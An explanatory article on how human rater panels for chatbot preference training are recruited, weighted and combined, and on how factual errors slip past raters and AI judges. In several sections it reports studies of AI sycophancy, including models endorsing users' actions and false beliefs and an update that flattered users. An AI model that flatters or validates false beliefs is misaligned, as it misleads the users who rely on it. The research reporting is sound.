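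User feedback also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and its results on standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. To fix the problem, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and says this removed much of the sycophancy before the rollback began. A chatbot's tone therefore depends on its instructions as well as on what raters have rewarded.

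### Do current models still have these habits?

Models released up to 2026 still write too much. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested chatbots on prompts that call for a short answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, wrote the least unnecessary text, less than much newer models such as GPT-5. The overall trend towards longer answers was weak, and models of similar age varied a lot. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), an October test of AI legal research, the experts' reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Much of the extra text was headings, background, and explanations of undisputed points. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words, so a model doesn't need 2,320 words to do well.

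Raters' preferences are only one possible cause of longer outputs. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the average length of outputs on benchmark questions has been growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and five a year for those that reason step by step. Longer reasoning can help a model solve hard problems, so developers have a reason to encourage it even if no rater likes long answers.

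Flattery also persists, though it may be decreasing. According to Wu and colleagues' review of verbal tics, Cheng and others found in a 2026 *Science* article that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, advice that validated participants made them less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the models that gave it. As raters, such people would reward the same behaviour. In Anthropic's own audit, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, averaged 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Both scores are low, but an AI system did the auditing, and the scores don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations.

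Developers can also cause errors by training a model to sound friendlier. Wu and colleagues report that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes matter, and they endorsed more false beliefs, especially when the user seemed sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall. Raters who follow a guideline that asks for warmth could therefore make a model less accurate without ever preferring a false answer to a true one.

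Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest models, and users' reports conflict. Some praise Opus 5.5 for clearer, less formulaic writing. One user complained that GPT-6 Astra's prose was denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models. That is nearly the opposite of the padded, friendly style that people usually blame on raters.

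## What can sampling and panel design correct?

A developer whose panel has too many young people can recruit more older people or give older raters' choices more weight, but neither corrects mistakes that every group makes. Which answers the raters see and which rule combines their judgements may matter as much as who is on the panel.

### Whom to recruit

*Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey. It advises developers to define the target population and then recruit a stratified sample through several channels, because any one channel will miss some people. Developers should also record raters' backgrounds, since they can't correct an imbalance they haven't measured. This is ordinary survey practice, and the paper doesn't test it on preference data.

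The target population is hard to define because statistics can't settle whose preferences ought to count. An American chatbot company could aim to represent American adults, its current users or everyone its answers affect. If its users are younger than the country as a whole, census quotas will give older people a larger share of the panel than they have of the conversations.

Balanced panels are also expensive. A team led by Meta hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to build the Community Alignment dataset, paying them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). The subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity include only 2,215 of those raters.

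### How to weight an unbalanced panel

Post-stratification corrects for an unbalanced panel after the raters have finished. It weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. In this invented example, raters choose between a bulleted answer and a plain one.

| Age group | Share of panel | Share of population | Weight per rater | Prefer the bulleted answer |
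|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 60% |
| Middle-aged | 20% | 35% | 1.75 | 50% |
| Older | 10% | 35% | 3.50 | 40% |

Without weighting, the panel's preference rate for the bulleted answer is 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 56%. Weighting by population shares lowers it to 0.3 × 60 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.35 × 40 = 49.5%, which is close to an even split.

Training would magnify the difference. If a chat model started with bullets in half its answers and the penalty β for drifting from its starting point were 0.1, training on the unweighted figure would in theory raise the share of bulleted answers to 92%, while training on the weighted figure would lower it to 45%. Most gaps between real groups are smaller than the ten points between neighbouring age groups in this example, so real corrections will usually be smaller too.

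The price of weighting is precision. If *w* is a rater's weight, the effective sample size is

*n*(effective) = (sum of all *w*)² / (sum of all *w*²)

With 1,000 raters, this comes to about 509. The 100 older raters now supply 35% of the result, so a few unusual people among them can shift it. The 95% margin of error grows from about 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 54%. If the developer had initially recruited 300 young, 350 middle-aged and 350 older people, everyone would have a weight of 1 and the margin would have stayed at 3.1 points.

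Weighting also assumes that the older people on the panel resemble the older people who aren't on it. HUMAINE, which weights its results by census figures, makes the same assumption about people who sign up for online studies. Suppose only 30% of all older people prefer the bulleted answer, but the older raters prefer it more often because they spend more time online. The true population figure is then 46%, so the weighted estimate of 49.5% is still too high.

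Adding more characteristics helps only up to a point. Three age bands, two genders, four levels of education and five regions make 120 combinations. A panel of 1,000 would average about eight people per combination, and some combinations would probably have nobody.

### How many raters per item?

Many preference datasets have one rater per pair of answers, as InstructGPT's did for most comparisons. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a single rater picks A 60% of the time. A majority vote picks A 68% of the time with five raters and 75% of the time with 11. Even with 21 raters, the vote picks the less popular answer about one time in six.

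A reward model can still learn when each pair gets only one judgement, because it pools many similar pairs. If raters choose the bulleted answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, the model can pick up that preference. But single judgements can't show whether raters' tastes differ, so that they would split 60–40 on every pair, or whether they all agree that bullets improve 60% of the answers and spoil the rest.

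The same question about how to spend a fixed budget arises when testing finished models against each other. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examined it with a simulator fitted to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive text and tweets about jobs. The simulator generates human ratings and the outputs of two AI models, one that reproduces the human pattern of ratings exactly and one that adds noise. The researchers checked which combinations of items and raters would reliably show that the first model was better.

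For each dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the designs that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. According to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a developer should usually add items to test whether a model matches the majority's verdict, but needs more raters per item to test whether it captures the range of opinion. With 1,000 ratings, a developer could have 1,000 items rated once each or 50 items rated 20 times each.

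Those simulations treated every rating as independent, although most raters judge many items and bring the same habits to all of them. A standard formula shows the cost. If each rater makes *m* judgements and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, then

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 100 raters making 20 judgements each and a correlation of only 0.05, 2,000 judgements are worth about 1,026 independent ones.

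Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, reran the comparison using real raters' full records. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to compare the models' accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The team tried only certain numbers of ratings, so the true increase could be anywhere between twofold and tenfold. These figures are also for an easy case, in which the worse model had 30% of its ratings scrambled, and comparing more similar models takes more data.

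Neither study used choices between two chatbot answers, so their numbers are a rough guide at best. But 1,000 people making two judgements each probably still provide more information about the public than 100 people making 20 each. Extra raters help less if something biases them all in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might do this, but they have no data yet.

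### Raters can choose only from what they see

An older rater who prefers plain prose can't express that preference if all the answers on the screen have bullet points. Recruiting more older raters or giving their ratings more weight won't help, because their ratings still won't show that preference.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found this problem with values. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for them in the five Community Alignment countries, in samples that matched each country by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, in their own language (Hindi or English in India), and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The researchers picked the other three so that two took opposite sides on some value and one was balanced.

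Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts from the World Values Survey: tradition and religion versus secular reasoning, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In every country the average person was near the middle on both, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

The 21 AI models tested varied much less. The researchers gave them the same prompts 20 times, and GPT-4o judged which values the answers favoured. In English, nearly all the average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers favoured tradition and security.

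The paper reports that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. That figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two contrasts, so it doesn't mean that people would reject 59% of the answers. Chance exaggerates how much people vary, because each person's score on a contrast rests on only about seven prompts, whereas a model's score covers all of them. But chance can't explain why the models' scores fall to one side of the average person's.

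The lack of variety affects the training data. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. When the researchers instead asked for all four answers at once and told the model to "represent diverse values", without naming any, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The paper calls this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

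To test whether varied answers improve training, the team used prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers: the original answers from 21 models, independent answers from one Llama model, and answers from the same Llama model when asked for variety. They then fine-tuned two Llama models on each set to express each of the four values in turn. With either of the first two sets, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the same models before fine-tuning only about half the time, as expected by chance. With the varied set, they did so about 70–90% of the time, even though its answers came from one model rather than 21.

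The experiment shows that a training method can't learn a preference when the candidate answers don't differ on it. Because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, we can't conclude that real users would be happier with the resulting models. A model asked for diverse values may also write caricatures of them, and its varied sets of answers still left out traditional ones 40% of the time.

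The finished dataset uses this method for the opening answers and contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The same approach could be used for presentation by including a plain answer and a formatted one in every set of candidates.

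### Whom does screening remove?

Developers also screen out raters who seem careless. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, dropped 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

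That is no higher than the 73% agreement between different raters in InstructGPT. The sample was only ten people and the tasks differed, but some of the apparent disagreement between raters may come from individuals changing their minds.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't reflect any settled opinion. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attribute 25 of the cases to people who had no real preference. Some of these may have another explanation, because PRISM participants often scored several answers side by side, so a score could depend on the other answers shown.

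The paper's most striking result comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to help with various requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% figure probably overstates the effect. The researchers divided raters at the median, so their filter removes half the panel, not just a few careless people. They then repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Their appendix counts 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 when only the less consistent half does. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%, while the two counts added together come close to 18.6%. The paper also reports that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about half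 as much.

The filter does change the result, though, because less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). Age, ethnicity, politics and other recorded traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, at least among the 97 people in that analysis. So the filter would remove many of the panel's more lenient members while leaving its demographics roughly the same, and a check of demographic balance wouldn't reveal the change.

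Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction. They measure inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. This doesn't test whether people contradict themselves. A rater who gives every request about self-harm a 90 looks perfectly consistent, while one who gives a request for safety information 20 and a request for instructions 95 looks inconsistent, though the second may have read more carefully. Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore remove people who make distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

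Repeating some items is a fairer test, because it compares raters' judgements with their own earlier ones. The paper recommends repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. On a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, 5% repetition adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. But the paper also recommends 15 to 20 repeats per person, so each rater must judge roughly 190 to 400 items. The median rater made only 67 comparisons for Community Alignment and 19 for PRISM. Spreading the work over more people represents the public better, but each person then judges fewer items, which makes careless raters harder to identify.

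Screening out raters for disagreeing with others would be worse. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

Developers can also adjust ratings instead of deleting them. *PEBS* (2026) proposes a separate correction for how each rater uses a 0–100 scale. The standard method multiplies a rater's apparent deviation from the average by

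*ω* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *V*)

where *τ*² measures how much raters really differ and *V* is the uncertainty about this particular rater. With plenty of ratings from one person, *V* is small and the correction is nearly full. With only a few, *ω* is close to zero and the method treats that person as average.

### Why the majority's favourite can lose

A developer with several ratings per pair of answers can take the majority's choice, average the ratings, or keep them all. Keeping them all worked best in Ali and colleagues' experiment. Even with one rating per pair, training combines different people's preferences, because a reward model gives each answer a single score.

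Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

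| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters put A first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. With β at 0.1, a chat model that gave A and B equally often before training on these scores would afterwards choose B over A about 95% of the time.

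The result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have won. So the choice of candidate answers affects which existing preference prevails, as well as which preferences the model can learn. Real datasets don't sample every pair equally, so the theorem describes actual reward models only approximately.

B's victory isn't obviously unfair, since everyone ranks B first or second, whereas 40% of raters put A last. The rule is harder to defend when a minority has much more at stake. In the paper's example, a chatbot that advises students can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point each because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2 points per user, but the response that mentions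 it loses 80% of the comparisons.

A perfectly representative panel would produce the same 80–20 result, so better sampling can't solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. A developer would have to ask people to rate how much the difference matters to them, and then account for differences in how they use the rating scale.

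The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If the 60% who want A falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but voters on a public ranking site might have a stake in the result.

The researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people's judgements conflict. They tried it on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. One version of the new model, which scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, did so on 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary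 model. The conflict in this data came from giving raters different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles disagreement between social groups.

A simpler approach is to mark contested pairs in the reward model's training. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 judge each training pair ten times and required a larger gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses when those judgments agreed. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The test had only 150 examples, and repeated judgments from one AI model are a doubtful substitute for the judgments of a divided public.

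### Juries, worst-served groups and personal models

With other rules, the choice of whose preferences count is explicit. To compare these rules, suppose the 60% group gives A, B and C satisfaction scores of 10, 8 and 0, and the 40% group gives them 0, 10 and 6.

| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of first choices | A | 60% put it first |
| Borda count | B | It wins 70% of its comparisons |
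| Highest average satisfaction | B | It averages 8.8, compared with 6 for A |
| Best result for the worst-served group | B | That group scores it 8, compared with 0 for A |
| Jury with seven of 12 seats for the smaller group | B | Seven jurors prefer it |
| Personalisation | A or B | Each group gets its favourite |

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method in the fifth row to detect toxic comments. The system learns to predict how each rater would label a new comment. A moderator decides who should sit on the jury, for example six women and six men. The system then repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters, predicts their votes and reports a typical verdict.

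Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the study. The share of non-White people in their juries was 2.9 times the share in the dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as large. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that a jury's make-up affects its verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better, since there was no agreed right answer. The system predicted individuals' labels with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. That fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that a person's past ratings are more informative than their demographics.

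A jury can't add opinions that are missing from the original panel. If a dataset has only a few non-binary raters, giving that group three seats means repeatedly reusing the same few people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to chatbot training by describing each rater's preferences as a mixture of a few shared reward models, but it is still a proof of concept.

Group-robust training follows the rule in the fourth row. Xu and colleagues give the example of MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that optimises for the worst-served group instead of the average person. It would protect the low-income students in the Pell Grant example if someone had identified them as a group. But a very small group can decide the outcome for everyone, and small groups have the least certain scores, so a developer might train its model on the quirks of a dozen people.

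Personalisation avoids choosing between groups' preferences by giving different users different answers. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a model trained for the average user suits hardly anyone. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model that answers everyone the same way will disappoint some of them, while a personalised one can satisfy both groups. The paper cites improvements of 15–30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks.

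The argument for personalisation is strongest for length, layout and tone. Fradkin and colleagues found that users disagree about tables and emoji, which supports it. But personalisation needs stable preferences and enough data about each user, and someone who changes their mind on a third of repeated comparisons doesn't provide a clear preference to train on.

Personalization could also make flattery worse, because a system that learns each person's preferences will learn who likes to be agreed with. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of manipulation and filter bubbles, and proposes limits that let style adapt to the user but keep safety rules the same for everyone. Factual content would also need to stay the same for everyone.

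## How can a rating process keep factual errors from winning?

A rating process can probably best keep factual errors from winning by having people or software check accuracy separately from everything else. In trials from 2025, raters caught more errors when they could see quotations from relevant web pages, and a model trained on automatically checked answers made far fewer false claims.

### When more raters make things worse

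In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes. Suppose 101 raters judge which of two answers is correct, independently of one another, and each is right with probability *p*. The chance that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of 101. If each rater is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the figure is about 16%, and extra raters lower it further. With 1,001 such raters, the majority would be right less than once in a thousand comparisons.

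Raters do better on some comparisons than on others. Suppose they are right 65% of the time in three quarters of comparisons, but only 40% of the time in the rest, where the wrong answer sounds much more confident. Each rater is then right about 59% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of 101 raters would be right 96% of the time. But because raters tend to err on the same comparisons, the panel would get almost all the ordinary comparisons right and almost all the others wrong, so it would be right about 75% of the time.

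Balancing or post-stratifying this panel won't help if confident answers mislead every group equally often, since diversity helps when groups make different mistakes. If confident prose misled only a third of the raters and the rest were still right 65% of the time, the majority would be right in about 92% of the difficult comparisons.

Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that shared evidence, language and concepts can all correlate people's errors. This probably happened to some extent in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which 475 people recruited through Prolific checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of five such raters would be right about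 90% of the time, but the actual majorities, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right only 80.6% of the time.

### Who should judge what?

A rater comparing the two answers about thawing chicken must judge whether the advice is safe, whether the headings help and whether the friendly opening is welcome, then combine these judgments into one choice. Coyne argues that such questions need different raters, because raters can play three different roles.

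Raters may stand in for the designers, answering as the designers would if they had the time. The InstructGPT team wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against rater applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Raters may instead supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, which gives designers who disagree a reason to reconsider. Or raters may have authority because they represent the public and the company has agreed to respect their decisions.

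| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | What this means for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Choose raters who know the subject |
| Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? | Evidence about a community's views | Use a representative sample and keep the spread of opinion |
| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | Choose a random, representative group |
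| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension, possibly with evidence about customers | Choose raters who can apply the company's wishes |

Confusing these roles can defeat the purpose of collecting ratings. A company that wants to learn a community's standards shouldn't remove raters for disagreeing with its staff. Raters who are told only to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own judgement or public opinion. Coyne suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why raters often disagree.

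Coyne mainly advises splitting ratings into parts and designing a separate process for each, although this costs more. Facts then go to people who can check them. Coyne leaves style mostly to the company, which has an interest in how its chatbot talks, but accepts that raters may know customers' tastes better. If the company wants to satisfy those tastes, it makes sense to have the people who will use the answers judge tone and format.

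The developer still has to combine the ratings for accuracy and presentation. Suppose Answer A is correct and scores 0.4 for presentation, Answer B is wrong and scores 1.2, and being correct is worth *w* extra points. A wins only if *w* is more than 0.8, and if B were presented even better, *w* would have to be larger. The developer could instead reject every answer that fails the factual check and compare only the rest on presentation. Good presentation then can't make up for an error, but the developer has to decide how serious an error must be to count. Coyne doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting qualities, but points out that combining them into a single training signal already weighs them implicitly.

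### Asking about accuracy separately

The easiest change is to ask raters for a separate accuracy score. Asking about errors also affects how people judge an answer overall. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had checked texts for a list of errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than raters who hadn't seen the list.

But raters can't report an error they haven't noticed, even in answer to a separate question. These raters, like Wu and Aji's crowdworkers, missed many factual errors even when asked about accuracy.

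Raters may also let one score influence another, even when they score each quality separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of individual qualities. Experts may be susceptible too. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared pairs of long literature surveys, and the survey they rated higher for its outline also won on content 69.4% of the time. Ratings for outline and references favoured the same survey only 58.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that headings and section titles influenced the content ratings, but it may also be that well-organised surveys usually have better content.

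AI judges can have the same problem more severely. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 scored several qualities of a text together, its scores correlated with each other at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people's scores. A developer who uses an AI judge should therefore ask it about accuracy in a separate request.

Splitting a rating into separate qualities can preserve most of the information about what people prefer overall. Raters in *SpeechCritic* (2026) compared speech on five qualities and chose an overall winner. The five ratings, weighted equally, predicted the overall winner in 93.0% of English–Japanese comparisons and 82.6% of English–Spanish ones. This could mean the five ratings capture most of what people care about, or that raters chose a favourite and rated it higher on every quality.

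### Experts and practice

Experts charge more per hour than lay raters but can cost less per correct judgement. If an expert is right 80% of the time and a lay rater 60% of the time, matching the expert takes a majority vote of 17 independent lay raters. At $15 an hour, the typical wage for US data workers in the union's survey, those 17 people cost $255 an hour, while some specialists charge $150. If the lay raters all tend to miss the same error, adding more of them may never match the expert's accuracy.

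These accuracy figures are invented, but Wu and Aji's graduates did penalise major errors far more than crowdworkers did. Experts can also disagree, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that this disagreement is not just noise to clean out of the data. If two pharmacists disagree about a dose, a third vote would produce a majority, but finding out why they disagree would be more useful.

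Practice may provide some of the benefit of credentials. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without any help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, a bigger gain than the earlier panel got from majority voting. However, some of the weaker raters may have dropped out, and the later raters seem to have worked more slowly, so the improvement may come partly from the extra time. The first group took about 2.4 minutes per rating, while the later groups, some of which had AI help, averaged 4.6 minutes.

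### What help should raters get?

Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They then sent people only the 280 sentences on which this share was 62% or less. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and majorities of unassisted raters were right 71.3% of the time.

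| Who checked the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted raters on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, but raters also saw search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The last method, which saves money by sending people only the cases where the AI is uncertain, cut errors by almost 30% compared with the AI alone. Roughly three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences on which the AI was confident, so no person checked them.

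Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of help raters received. In ten parallel experiments, raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's own verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the AI's verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing raters a pair of AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no clear difference.

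This is a reason to be careful with AI-written critiques, which point out possible flaws in an answer. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which CriticGPT, a model that writes such critiques, did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than the model alone.

Once the raters had more practice, search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether such tools help its current raters.

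Raters need time even when they have search results. In the study, people who saw quotations made about 15 ratings an hour. At $15 an hour and six ratings per sentence, each sentence costs about $6, and a 20-sentence answer costs about $120. Sending people only the 15% of sentences the AI is unsure about would lower the cost to about $18, plus the cost of running the AI. That is still expensive for one answer, because reward models need thousands of comparisons.

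### Comparing answers in the same style

Developers can also show raters two answers that look alike, which prevents presentation from affecting the choice. Style control, by contrast, adjusts for presentation after people have voted, and developers use counterfactual examples to retrain the reward model.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, came close to testing this. GPT-4o-mini wrote two long factual answers to each prompt, and the researchers planted errors in one of them. Three non-expert raters called a tie 18% of the time on average. When they chose an answer, they picked the one without planted errors 76.8% of the time. If each tie counts as half correct, their accuracy was about 72%. The raters still missed many errors, even though the same model had written both answers in a similar way. The study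 had no unmatched pairs for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the matching helped.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a version of matching in training. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write eight answers to each prompt, used software to find the share of correct claims in each, and paired answers that differed widely in accuracy but by less than 10% in length. After direct preference optimisation on these pairs, the share of false claims in the model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4%. The improvement is useful, but the method requires several answers to each prompt and matches them on length, not on confidence or layout.

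### Can AI judges replace the raters?

AI judges are fast and cheap, but many favour formatting more than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on answers with identical content, with and without formatting. Four strongly preferred the formatted version, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was closer to neutral. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two people. The human sample is too small to show whether people have a preference, but the gap between people and the most biased judges is large.

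*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists other known biases, including preferences for longer answers, polite wording and references that may be irrelevant or invented. To test for such biases directly, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs plain correct answers with polished wrong ones. In one pair, the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The wrong answer is that phones die, and it cites "Sokolov et al." as having documented this.

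Ordinary tests can hide this weakness because the more informative-looking answer is usually also right. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), AI judges of answers about images were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

Some AI judges don't reward length. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of smaller specialised models but didn't earn higher scores for their length, and the correlation between length and the judge's score was at most 0.15. Length bias seems to depend on the judge, the task and the instructions, so a developer has to measure it each time.

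Search tools help some AI judges much more than others. Findeis and colleagues raised a simple GPT-4o judge's accuracy on the pairs with planted errors from 63% to 81% by letting it check claims on the web. More detailed instructions, which told GPT-4o to write its own answer first, raised accuracy to 78% without search, and adding search to those instructions gained only two more points, so developers have reason to try better instructions before paying for searches.

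Running code made a bigger difference. Without it, the judges picked the correct solution to hard programming problems 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The wrong solutions came from GPT-4, and the researchers suggest that the judges may prefer text written by models like themselves. Code execution raised the accuracy of the judge with detailed instructions from 38% to 72%. On hard mathematics problems, that same judge did better without the tools than any judge did with them.

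Adding more AI judges does little good, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. The average correlation between their errors was 0.44, so the usual formula for correlated raters gives

*n*(effective) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2

The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member and a predicted 99.5% if its members' errors had been independent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped.

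On a different task, judging how two sentences relate, Kohli estimates that ten human judgements are worth four to six independent ones, while the nine AI judges are again worth little more than two. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the majority view of 100 people was used as the right answer. Even so, it suggests a mixed panel of people and AI judges would be safer than a larger panel of AI judges.

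### Rewards that software can check

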